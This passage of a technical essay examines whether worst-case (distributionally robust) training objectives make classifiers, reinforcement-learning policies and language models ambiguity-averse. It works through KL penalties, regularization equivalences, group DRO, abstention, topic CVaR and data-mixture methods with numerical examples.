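| KL penalty with $\theta = 10$, both urns | 3.8, refuses | 3.8, refuses | 3.8, refuses |
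| Exponential utility, risk aversion 0.1 | 3.8, refuses | 3.8, refuses | 3.8, refuses |
| Average of the worst 80 per cent, unknown urn only | 3.75, refuses | 3.75, refuses | 5, accepts |
| Average of the worst 80 per cent, both urns | 3.75, refuses | 3.75, refuses | 3.75, refuses |

An agent that applies the worst case only to the unknown urn is ambiguity-averse. If it applies the worst case to both urns, it discounts bets on the known 5–5 urn just as much and has no preference for known odds.

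Strzalecki uses the comparison to measure $\theta$. The sure amount a person accepts in place of the known-odds bet shows her attitude to risk. If she accepts less for the unknown urn, the gap between the two amounts gives $\theta$. Someone who values the known-odds ticket at 5 and the unknown-urn ticket at 3.8 cares only about expected value when the odds are known, and her $\theta$ is 10.

An engineer who trains a ticket-buying policy from records of past draws has to make the same choice about which probabilities to doubt. If she lets the worst case reweight all the records, losing draws can become more common for the 5–5 urn as easily as for the other urn. Training on one kind of ticket at a time then discourages buying the known-odds ticket as much as the unknown ones. For the policy to favour known odds, she has to keep the 5–5 urn at even odds in every distribution in the ambiguity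 set. Premise 1 therefore depends on the shape of the set as well as on taking a minimum over it. Sets that surround the whole training distribution without distinguishing known probabilities from unknown ones don't have the required shape.

Doubting some probabilities more than others is also enough to produce ambiguity aversion. Hashidate studies a decision-maker with several models of the world who applies one KL penalty, $\lambda$, to departures from each model and another, $\xi$, to departures from the weights she puts on the models. A smaller penalty means more distrust. Suppose she thinks the unknown urn holds either 3 or 7 red balls, with equal weight, and she also applies $\lambda$ to draws from the 5–5 urn. If $\lambda = \xi = 10$, all three tickets are worth 3.8 to her. If she distrusts her weights more and lowers $\xi$ to 1, each unknown ticket falls to about 2.8 while the known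 one stays at 3.8. She then prefers a sure payment of 3 to either unknown ticket, but prefers the known ticket to that payment.

Hashidate proves that the two penalties reduce to a single penalty exactly when they are equal. The agent then chooses like someone with exponential utility who believes the weighted average of the models. When the penalties differ, the agent's caution about a small bet depends on the share of the bet's variance that comes from disagreement among the models. That share is 16 per cent for the red ticket and zero for the ticket on the 5–5 urn, so no single level of risk aversion fits all the agent's choices. Two unequal penalties can therefore express ambiguity aversion in a way that a single penalty on everything can't.

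### Worst cases that are penalties on the model

Regularization means adding a penalty to a training objective to discourage extreme solutions. Engineers use it to stop models from fitting chance patterns in the training data, usually without considering unknown probabilities.

A linear model predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of its inputs. Suppose the engineer measures error by $|y - w\cdot x|$ and worries that future inputs will be shifted. Her ambiguity set contains every distribution she can produce by moving the training inputs an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$, with the correct answers left alone. This is a *Wasserstein* ambiguity set, named after a measure of distance between distributions that counts how far one has to move probability to turn one into the other. Moving an input by a distance $d$ changes the prediction by at most $\|w\|d$, where $\|w\|$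 is the length of the weight vector, and a move along $w$ in the right direction increases the error by that full amount. The worst-case objective is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |y_i - w\cdot x_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|.$$

With weights of 3 and 4 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.5. If the engineer instead measures a move by the largest change in any single input, the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.7. This is the lasso penalty, which statisticians use to set the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. The exact equality relies on a linear model, inputs that can move anywhere, and a loss that grows at a bounded rate. In a deep network, the effect of moving an input varies across the input space, so a penalty on the weights generally gives only an upper bound on the worst case.

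Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved similar results for reinforcement learning. They start with decision problems whose transition probabilities are known but whose rewards are uncertain. In each state, the vector of rewards for the available actions can be anywhere within distance $\alpha$ of its nominal value. A policy's worst-case value equals its ordinary value minus a penalty of $\alpha\|\pi_s\|$ in every state $s$ it visits, where $\pi_s$ is the vector of its action probabilities in that state.

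Suppose an agent makes a single decision between two actions that both have a nominal reward of 1, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Always choosing the same action has a penalty of 0.5 and a worst-case reward of 0.5. Flipping a fair coin has a penalty of 0.35 and a worst-case reward of 0.65. The penalty favours random choice because the adversary then has to spread the same budget over both rewards.

If the transition probabilities are uncertain too, another term appears that depends on the values of the states the agent may reach next. An ordinary penalty on the policy can't reproduce this term, so Derman and colleagues regularize the policy and the values together. Their method requires an uncertainty set that is separate for each state and not too large. On a maze of 25 squares, they calculated the worst-case value of a policy in 0.02 seconds by regularization, while the usual robust calculation took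 54.8 seconds and gave the same answer. An engineer can therefore train a robust policy without computing a minimum over models, or choose a regularizer for convenience and get robustness with it.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, to encourage exploration and make training more stable. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that such a policy is also optimal against an imaginary opponent who alters the rewards. They replace the entropy bonus with a closely related KL penalty on departures from a reference policy $\pi_0$. For a single decision, the objective is

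$$\max_\pi \left\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\right\}.$$

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy chooses between them evenly, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy chooses the better action with probability 0.73 and has a regularized score of 0.62. The opponent's most damaging move is to lower the better action's reward by 0.38 and raise the other's by 0.62. Both actions then have a reward of 0.62, so changing the policy's probabilities wouldn't increase its expected reward.

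For every change of rewards open to the opponent, the policy earns at least 0.62 on average. But the opponent's options are limited. If $\Delta r(a)$ is the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward of action $a$, the changes must satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta \Delta r(a)} \le 1,$$

which means that a cut to one reward requires a rise in another. If the better action's reward simply drops to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the policy earns 0.51, below the supposed floor. The guarantee covers a trade-off between rewards, and an agent facing a plain loss of income would get no protection from it.

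Eysenbach and Levine connected entropy bonuses to robustness in 2021, but Brekelmans and colleagues dispute part of that account. Plots in the earlier paper suggested that the policies were not robust even to the reward function they were trained on. In the example, the policy earns 0.73 under the original reward, but an entropy bonus of 0.58 raises its score to 1.31, so the original reward falls short of the supposed guarantee. Replacing the bonus with a KL penalty relative to the uniform policy lowers the score by a constant 0.69, to 0.62, which puts the original reward back inside the set that the guarantee covers.

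A KL formula can also arise without an opponent. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that chooses a probability distribution over models and then draws one at random. The learner minimizes its average loss plus $\lambda$ times the divergence from a reference distribution. Suppose two models have losses of 0 and 100, the reference distribution weights them equally, and $\lambda = 100$ with KL divergence. The calculation is then the same as for the coin gamble, with a minimum of 38 and a probability of 0.27 on the outcome of 100. But here 100 is a loss, and the learner lowers its probability from one half to reduce the average loss, whereas in the coin gamble an imaginary opponent lowers the chance of a win. The same expression can therefore represent pessimism about the world or a learner's freedom to choose,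 depending on who controls the distribution.

### What the finished model can reveal

Two objectives that give every possible model the same score have the same best models. An engineer might train a linear model with a weight penalty of $0.1\|w\|$ to guard against shifted inputs or to keep the weights small. No test of the model could show which reason the engineer had, because the training would be the same either way.

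A defender of premise 1 could reply that many of these equivalences hold only at one setting. The objection has force when the engineer takes the worst case over a fixed set instead of adding a penalty. In the coin gamble, the set of distributions with a KL divergence of at most 0.11 from even odds has the same worst case as the penalty with $\theta = 100$, a 0.27 chance of winning. If the prize doubles to 200, the worst case over the set is still 0.27, so the value doubles from 26.9 to 53.8, but the worst case under the penalty falls to 0.12. Daunas and colleagues find the same dependence in their learning problem, where the penalty and the set give the same solution only when their sizes match, and the matching size depends on the data.

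Valuations under the fixed set also no longer match exponential utility. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion needs a coefficient of about 0.022 to value the smaller gamble at 26.9 and about 0.011 to value the larger at 53.8, so no single coefficient fits both valuations. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) describes a similar difference between the penalty and the set for choices over time, where the two are observationally equivalent but imply different rankings of consumption streams.

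*Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (Aboussalah, 2026) studies an investor who has logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 1, and considers every model within a given KL divergence of a reference model. In any one market, if doubt is modest, this investor holds the same portfolio as someone who trusts the reference model but has a higher relative risk aversion. How much higher depends on the market. In the standard Black–Scholes model of stock prices, doubt has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from the stock's Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return above the safe rate divided by its volatility. If that amount is 0.2, the investor behaves like someone with risk aversion 2 when the Sharpe ratio is 0.4, and 1.33 when it is 0.8. When the ratio is 0.2, the investor buys no stock.

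Aboussalah shows that an investor with a large enough ambiguity set has a range of prices at which they refuse both to buy and to sell, which resembles refusing both the red and the black ticket. He also shows that investors with constant relative risk aversion never have such a range. Refusing both sides of a trade therefore can't be explained by constant relative risk aversion, but an investor who knows the odds and looks only at the average of the worst outcomes can also refuse both.

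With a fixed KL penalty, new payoffs or new data can't separate ambiguity aversion from risk aversion, as long as all the probabilities are in doubt. The penalized objective is equivalent to exponential utility for every payoff and every reference distribution. Aboussalah finds a similar result for an investor with logarithmic utility, whose choices under the penalty match a single level of relative risk aversion in every market.

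Even where the reply succeeds, the evidence comes from retraining the model on several datasets, or with several prizes, which could show whether the engineer had fixed a set or a penalty. A finished policy isn't retrained when the prize doubles, so its choices may follow the set, the penalty or neither.

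## Classifiers for which worst-case training changes little or nothing

Suppose an ambiguity set lets an imaginary adversary reweight the examples in a dataset, at most doubling the weight of any one. One classifier mislabels 10 per cent of the examples and another mislabels 15 per cent. The adversary does the most damage by doubling the weight of every mistake, so the worst-case error rates are 20 and 30 per cent. An engineer would therefore pick the first classifier whether she compared worst-case or ordinary error rates. If worst-case and ordinary training always agreed in this way, premise 2, that worst-case training yields a different model, would be false for classifiers.

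### Error rates that keep their order

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that the ranking of classifiers stays the same when the ambiguity set contains every distribution within a given *f-divergence* of the training distribution. An f-divergence, such as KL divergence, is a measure of distance that depends only on the ratios of new to old probabilities. The adversary can change how much each case counts but can't introduce cases that never occur in the training distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, one classifier has a lower worst-case error than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary error, as long as its worst-case error is below 100 per cent.

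The proof relies on the loss having only two values. The adversary gains nothing by favouring one mistake over another, so it can weight all mistakes equally. The worst-case error then depends only on the share of cases the classifier gets wrong, and it rises with that share until it reaches 100 per cent. This holds for any type of model and any amount of data.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, proved the same for CVaR, where the adversary can multiply any example's weight by at most $1/\alpha$:

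$$\text{worst-case error} = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\text{ordinary error}}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

Doubling corresponds to $\alpha = 1/2$. The formula holds only if the classifier always gives the same input the same label. Suppose an engineer has five classifiers, each wrong on 10 per cent of the examples, and no two are wrong on the same example. She picks one at random for each prediction. The average error is still 10 per cent, but no example has more than a 20 per cent chance of a wrong label. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst-case error is 20 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for any one classifier alone. Randomizing hedges against the worst case here, as it did for the bettor who flipped a coin between red and black.

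Training algorithms rarely minimize the number of mistakes directly, because that number changes in jumps as the parameters change. They instead minimize a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, which is larger for confident mistakes than for narrow ones. The adversary can then increase the loss more by favoring confident mistakes, so the result about error rates no longer applies.

Hu and colleagues first consider the case where the training distribution is known exactly and the classifier can be any function. They assume a smooth f-divergence and a standard loss, such as the logistic or cross-entropy loss, for which ordinary training gives the most probable label for each input. Worst-case training then gives the same labels. Suppose 70 per cent of patients with a certain scan have a disease. For "healthy" to be the better answer, the adversary would have to weight the healthy cases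 more than 7/3 times as heavily as the diseased ones. But if the classifier answered "healthy", the diseased cases would have the larger losses, and the adversary would do better by moving weight back to them, so "healthy" can't be the answer at the optimum. The proof covers every input with nonzero probability under the worst-case distribution, and at least one optimal classifier also gives the ordinary labels on all other inputs.

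For limited models and finite data, Hu and colleagues proved that every stationary point of the worst-case objective is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A stationary point is a parameter setting where gradient-based training can come to rest, and a steeper loss is one that rises faster where predictions are already bad. The result applies to any differentiable loss and any model with a single numerical output, including a deep network. The loss is steeper because the adversary, which chooses the worst case, gives more weight to examples with larger losses. With a KL set, the weight is proportional to $e^{\text{loss}/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ depends on the size of the set and on the losses. If $\gamma = 1$, an example with a loss of 2 gets 6.7 times as much weight as one with a loss of 0.1.

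A steeper loss can change the model, so premise 2 isn't strictly false here. But an engineer could get the same change from ordinary training, and it may not help. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL set. Compared with ERM, worst-case training raised the average test error on all eight, from 15.3 to 15.4 per cent on one and from 25.2 to 30.8 per cent on another. Since worst-case and ordinary errors rank classifiers alike, the worst-case errors were generally higher too. Hu and colleagues suspect the steeper loss made training too sensitive to outliers. They think a steeper loss may give real robustness in predicting numbers instead of labels, where engineers often use the same loss in training and testing.

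### Networks that fit every training example

Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and can fit every example almost perfectly. Once the loss on every example is close to zero, so is the loss under every reweighting, which leaves worst-case training little to improve. Similarly, a straight line can pass through two points however they are weighted. The weights matter only when a third point lies off that line, because no straight line can then fit all three.

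Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this with *group DRO*. The engineer divides the training data into groups and takes the worst case over every mixture of them, as in the two-hospital example. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. The trained network receives the input without its group label.

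Sagawa and colleagues chose groups in which a misleading cue fails. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize hair colour, and blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

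| Dataset | ERM, trained to convergence | Group DRO, trained to convergence | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence, ERM and group DRO both labelled at least 99 per cent of the training examples correctly in every group. Group DRO then gave the same worst-group test accuracy as ERM on CelebA and almost the same on MultiNLI, though it was 17 percentage points better on Waterbirds. Stopping early kept the networks from fitting every example, and the two methods then got different examples wrong. Worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.1 per cent with ERM and 74.2 per cent with group DRO. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on CelebA, where worst-group test accuracy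 was 37.8 per cent with ERM and 86.7 per cent with group DRO.

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, so reweighting might still lead to a different fit. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed when it doesn't. They analyse any algorithm that minimizes a weighted average loss, including those that change the weights during training, such as group DRO. In linear regression, each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights affect how much of each input is added, but the total change is still a combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the training targets. All these algorithms therefore end with the same model if they start from the same parameters and reach zero training error.

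Zhai and colleagues confirmed this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one). ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Adding a small penalty on the parameters didn't change this result. A penalty a hundred times larger produced three different models, but it also prevented them from fitting the data. In classification with the logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit, but their direction converges to the *max-margin classifier*, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. The weights don't affect this direction, provided they settle at positive values.

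The regression result extends to very wide neural networks, whose outputs under the two kinds of training become arbitrarily close as the width grows. But networks in this limit behave almost like linear models throughout training, unlike many real networks. The theorem also assumes that training continues indefinitely.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why the stopping time matters. They trained a small network on four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Under ordinary training, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With loss weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. They also proved that, in a simplified model, suitable weights make the network learn the rare distinctions as quickly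 as the common ones, although weighted and ordinary training eventually reach the same outputs.

Evidence from larger comparisons is mixed. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which reweighting was no better than ERM on most real datasets, and which attributed earlier successes to poorly tuned ERM baselines. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites findings that reweighting affects larger models less than smaller ones. But *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO noticeably improved average accuracy across groups on most of its datasets, though the gains were smaller than those from two competing methods and smaller than expected from group DRO's reputation. Whether premise 2 holds for a deep classifier therefore depends heavily on how the engineer regularizes it and when she stops training.

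### When worst-case training picks a different classifier

Suppose 90 per cent of patients belong to a majority group and 10 per cent to a minority. Classifier A errs on 5 per cent of the majority and 40 per cent of the minority. Classifier B errs on 10 per cent of the majority and 15 per cent of the minority. The table compares them under five objectives.

| Objective | Error of A (%) | Error of B (%) | Preferred |
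|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (ERM) | 8.5 | 10.5 | A |
| Worst case, any patient's weight at most doubled | 17 | 21 | A |
| Worst case, minority share between 10 and 20 per cent | 12 | 11 | B |
| Worst group (group DRO) | 40 | 15 | B |
| Ordinary average, minority weighted at 30 per cent | 15.5 | 11.5 | B |

The adversary who can double any patient's weight doubles both error rates. An adversary who can change only the group shares has to raise the weight of the whole minority, including patients the classifier labels correctly. This hurts A more, because A does much worse in the minority. Hu and colleagues confirm that their theorems don't apply to sets built from groups. In their experiments on recognizing letters, training against an adversary who could vary the shares of the two classes cut the worst-case error from 36.6 to 22.5 per cent but raised the ordinary error from 14.3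 to 19.3 per cent.

B can also be the better choice under ordinary training, which minimises average error. If the minority has weight $w$, the average error is $0.05 + 0.35w$ for A and $0.10 + 0.05w$ for B, so B is better whenever $w$ is above one sixth. An engineer who is certain that 30 per cent of a hospital's patients will belong to the minority would therefore choose B without using a worst-case objective.

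Sagawa and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the worst-case solution also minimizes the average loss for some fixed weighting of the groups, which is a single distribution in the ambiguity set. The main condition is that the loss is a convex function of the parameters. Deep networks don't satisfy it, and Sagawa and colleagues give a non-convex example in which no such weighting exists. The same can happen when choosing from a short list of classifiers. Suppose one makes no errors in the first group and 50 per cent in the second, another has these figures reversed, and a third makes 30 per cent errors in each group. Group DRO picks the third, but for every weighting of the groups, one of the other two has an average error of 25 per cent or less.

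Weighting groups by their size can also fail in practice. Sagawa and colleagues gave each group equal total weight and tuned regularization and stopping time. Their networks reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 91.4, but 64.8 per cent on MultiNLI, below ERM's 66.4 and well below group DRO's 77.7. Training with a worst-case objective can therefore produce a network that the usual reweighting would miss, and sometimes one that no reweighting would produce. But the engineer selects that network, through her training algorithm, before anyone uses it.

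Once deployed, B gives a scan the same label whether the doctors know the exact mix of patients or know nothing about it, because this knowledge isn't part of B's input. Someone certain that all of B's labels were correct would also give the same ones, so a single as-if belief always fits them, and the labels alone can't show ambiguity aversion. Like any classifier that must label every input, B has no option that corresponds to the sure payment in the three-ticket test.

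### Classifiers that may abstain

A classifier that can abstain has an option with a certain outcome. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that give a label only when their confidence is above a threshold. Confidence is calculated from the probability that the model assigns to its most probable label. For models trained by ERM, abstaining more often raised average accuracy, but on CelebA it lowered accuracy in the worst group, where the models were often confident and wrong. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of the inputs raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent in the second worst. For models trained with group DRO, abstaining improved accuracy in every group.

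Worst-case training thus affects which inputs such a classifier leaves unlabeled. On one artificial dataset in the 2026 reproducibility study, group DRO also lowered the network's confidence, which would make it abstain more often at the same threshold. The threshold applies only to the predicted probability, so a classifier that gives "disease" a probability of 0.5 treats the case the same way whether half of many similar patients were ill or information was lacking. More frequent abstention therefore doesn't show caution about unfamiliar cases.

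Worst-case training can change more when the classifier learns when to abstain as part of that training. Suppose a correct label earns 10, a wrong one earns nothing and abstaining earns 4. The classifier sees two kinds of scan. Half of the patients with standard scans have the disease, while the share among patients with new scans could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. The engineer's ambiguity set keeps the odds for standard scans fixed and varies only those for new scans. Either label earns 5 on average for a standard scan, but 3 in the worst case for a new one. Among classifiers that don't randomize, the one with the best worst case therefore labels the standard scans and abstains on the new ones.

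As in the three-ticket test, no single belief explains these choices, so a worst-case objective can produce ambiguity aversion when the classifier is allowed to abstain. Whether it does depends on the engineer's other decisions. If she lets the adversary double the weight of any patient, including those with standard scans, the best classifier abstains on both kinds of scan. If she allows random labels, labeling the new scans by a fair coin flip earns 5 on average whatever the share, and the best classifier never abstains.

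The trained classifier has also learned to abstain on one kind of scan, much like the agent that avoided grey urns. If doctors later established that exactly half of the patients with new scans have the disease, the classifier would keep abstaining on those scans until an engineer retrained it.

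## Language models and other predictors: a worst-case forecast is one distribution

A classifier that may abstain can choose between labelling a case and taking a sure result, but a probabilistic predictor only outputs a probability for every possible outcome, such as rain or no rain, or each word that might come next in a sentence. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, treat quoting a distribution as an act, with a score as its payoff. This is the only kind of act available to a predictor, so premise 3 of the inference, that the model makes choices, is true of it only in a limited sense.

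The usual score in machine learning is log loss. If the predictor gave probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred, its loss is $-\ln q$, so the loss is 0.11 when $q$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when $q$ is 0.1. Expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

### The report with the best worst case

The entropy of a distribution $P$, written $H(P)$, is the expected log loss from reporting $P$ when outcomes are drawn from $P$. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Grünwald and Dawid show that if the ambiguity set is closed and convex, meaning it contains its limits and every mixture of its members, the report with the lowest worst-case log loss is the member with the highest entropy. This holds for any finite number of outcomes and, under further conditions, for infinitely many.

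If this member, $P^*$, is the true distribution, every report has an expected loss of at least $H(P^*)$, so every report's worst-case expected loss is at least $H(P^*)$. When the set is closed and convex, reporting $P^*$ gives an expected loss of at most $H(P^*)$ whichever member is true, so it minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the member of the set with the highest entropy is the one closest to even odds. If the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.6, a report of 0.5 has an expected log loss of 0.693 whatever the true probability is. The midpoint, 0.45, has a higher expected loss of 0.718 if the true probability is 0.6. If the set runs from 0.6 to 0.9, a report of 0.6 has the lowest worst-case loss, 0.673. The worst case is 0.693 for a report of 0.5 and 0.727 for the midpoint, 0.75. The Brier score, which measures squared error, leads to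 the same best report for each set.

Convexity matters because the best worst-case report for a non-convex set may not be the set's highest-entropy member. If the probability can only be 0.3 or 0.8, the member with the higher entropy is 0.3, but the best report is 0.5, which isn't in the set.

Ellsberg's urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, so the ambiguity set gives red a probability of one third and black anything from 0 to two thirds. The worst-case forecast is the member of this set with the highest entropy, which gives each colour one third. Someone who bet using this forecast would be indifferent between red and black, and between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". She would not show the preferences that Ellsberg found, even though the forecast came from a worst case over the same distributions his subjects faced.

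### Ticket prices

Suppose one ticket pays 100 if the event happens and another pays 100 if it doesn't. A maxmin bettor pays at most the worst-case value of each ticket. A forecast user who cares only about expected value instead values each ticket using the reported probability.

| Ambiguity set | Buyer | Highest price, event | Highest price, no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Maxmin bettor | 30 | 40 |
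| 0.3 to 0.6 | User of the report (0.5) | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Maxmin bettor | 60 | 10 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | User of the report (0.6) | 60 | 40 |

The maxmin bettor's two prices add up to 70 for both sets, and the missing 30 reflects the width of the interval. The user's prices add up to 100 because the probabilities in a single distribution add up to 1. The user can't tell from the report how wide the interval was, because a predictor also reports 0.5 for a set from 0.4 to 0.6, for a set from 0.1 to 0.9, and for a coin it knows is fair. In the three-ticket test, it would report even odds for both the urn with 3 to 7 red balls and the 5–5 urn, so a user who relied on it would prefer all three tickets to the sure payment of 4.

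When the set runs from 0.6 to 0.9, the worst-case forecast is cautious about only one of the two tickets. Worst-case training lowers the report from the midpoint of 0.75 to 0.6, so the user pays no more for a ticket on the event than a maxmin bettor would. But the lower report also raises her price for the opposite ticket from 25 to 40. If the true probability of the event is 0.9, that ticket is worth 10, and she loses 30 on average. With the other set, the worst-case report of 0.5 is above the midpoint of 0.45, so she pays more for the event than she would have at the midpoint.

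Worst-case training with log loss pulls the forecast toward even odds regardless of which outcome anyone has bet on, whereas a maxmin bettor lowers her estimate of whichever outcome would pay her. This may prevent some overconfident forecasts, but it doesn't amount to ambiguity aversion, because a predictor that was certain the probability was 0.6 would also report 0.6.

The forecasts don't form a single distribution if the engineer trains a separate yes-or-no predictor for each colour in Ellsberg's urn and takes a separate worst case for each. The predicted probabilities are then one third for red and one half each for black and yellow, which add up to more than 1. But a user relying on them would pay more for a bet on black than for a bet on red, whereas most of Ellsberg's subjects preferred to bet on red.

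### Training a language model for the worst mix of topics

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Ordinary training minimizes the average log loss, so the model fits common kinds of text more closely than rare ones. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* using perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word. A model trained on restaurant reviews from Yelp had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, the same as if it had given equal probability to 32 words each time. Perplexity on reviews rose to 43 when they made up only 10 per cent of the training text and news made up the rest.

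Oren and colleagues wanted a single model that would work for an unknown mix of topics. They applied CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, to topics instead of sentences. Their objective, topic CVaR, is

$$\min_\theta \sup_{p_z} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_{x|z}\|p_\theta)\right], \qquad p_z(z) \le \frac{p_z^{\text{train}}(z)}{\alpha} \text{ for every topic } z.$$

Here $p_{x|z}$ is the distribution of sentences on topic $z$, $p_\theta$ is the language model, and $p_z$ is the mix of topics that the imaginary adversary chooses. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary can make a topic at most five times as common as in the training text. The KL term is the model's loss in excess of the best achievable on that topic. If the objective used the raw loss instead, the adversary would favour topics that are hard to predict even for a perfect model.

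A simpler example than the one Oren and colleagues use shows the difference. Suppose reviews are drawn from two equally likely sentences and news from four equally likely sentences, and 10 per cent of the training text is reviews. The adversary may choose any mix of reviews and news.

| Objective | Probability of each review sentence | Probability of each news sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.05 | 0.225 |
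| Worst-case log loss | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Worst-case excess loss | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The second row is the maximum-entropy distribution, as the theorem requires. It gives news two thirds of the probability because news has more variety. The third row divides the probability equally between the topics. Grünwald and Dawid show that their minimax results broadly extend to losses measured relative to the best achievable loss, and the solution is again one distribution. An engineer certain that half of all future text would be reviews could get the model in the third row by ordinary training on an even mix.

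To train a full-sized version, Oren and colleagues used a program to sort the sentences into ten topics by their words. They estimated the difficulty of each topic with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. During training, their algorithm keeps a running average of the excess loss on each topic and gives the topics with the highest averages the largest shares allowed. Sentences from these topics have up to five times their usual influence on the parameters, and the other sentences have a tenth of their usual influence. They added this minimum influence, and kept $\alpha$ at 0.2 or above, because training was unstable without these limits.

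On the mixture with 10 per cent reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on Yelp by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, reversing about half of the increase caused by adding news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which weren't in the training text. When the ambiguity set let the adversary reweight individual sentences instead of topics, perplexity went above 80, because the worst case could consist entirely of garbled sentences. Removing the correction for difficulty made the model concentrate almost entirely on news.

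Topic CVaR gave higher probabilities than ordinary training did to typical restaurant sentences about food and service, and lower probabilities to some unusual sentences about accidents and addresses. The finished model receives no topic label or description of the ambiguity set. The training adversary's only remaining effect is on the sentence probabilities.

### Data mixtures and preference tuning

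More recent methods often use the worst case to choose the training data. *DoReMi*, a 2023 method for weighting the sources in a training corpus, minimizes the worst-case excess loss across sources relative to a reference model, according to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026). The paper also warns that the weights can fluctuate widely when a model is trained on each text only once, as large language models usually are.

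In *GRAPE*, Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025) take the worst case over the tasks a model should learn. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the tasks on which the model is improving most slowly, then draws more training text from the sources that help with them. They tested it on six question-answering benchmarks, with models of 125 million and 700 million parameters.

| Data mixture | Average accuracy, smaller model (%) | Average accuracy, larger model (%) |
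|---|---|---|
| All sources equally | 40.9 | 48.1 |
| Adaptive sources, equal task weights | 42.5 | 48.7 |
| GRAPE | 44.2 | 49.6 |

For the larger model, GRAPE matched or improved on the equal mixture's accuracy on all six tasks, while the method with equal task weights fell below it on three. In a second experiment, GRAPE adjusted the mix of six widely used European languages and improved the prediction of text in eight others, including Turkish and Polish. The models were small, and Fan and colleagues didn't search all the algorithm's settings. They also found that the larger model's training came to focus heavily on one difficult task. An engineer who chose the same schedule of texts for any other reason would have trained the same model.

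Preference tuning comes later, when engineers adjust a language model using pairs of answers in which a person or a scoring program has marked the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns this into a forecasting problem. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before tuning and $\pi$ the model after it, the implied probability that a labeller prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

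where $\beta$ controls how far tuning moves the model. DPO minimizes the log loss of this probability, so the results about worst-case reports apply.

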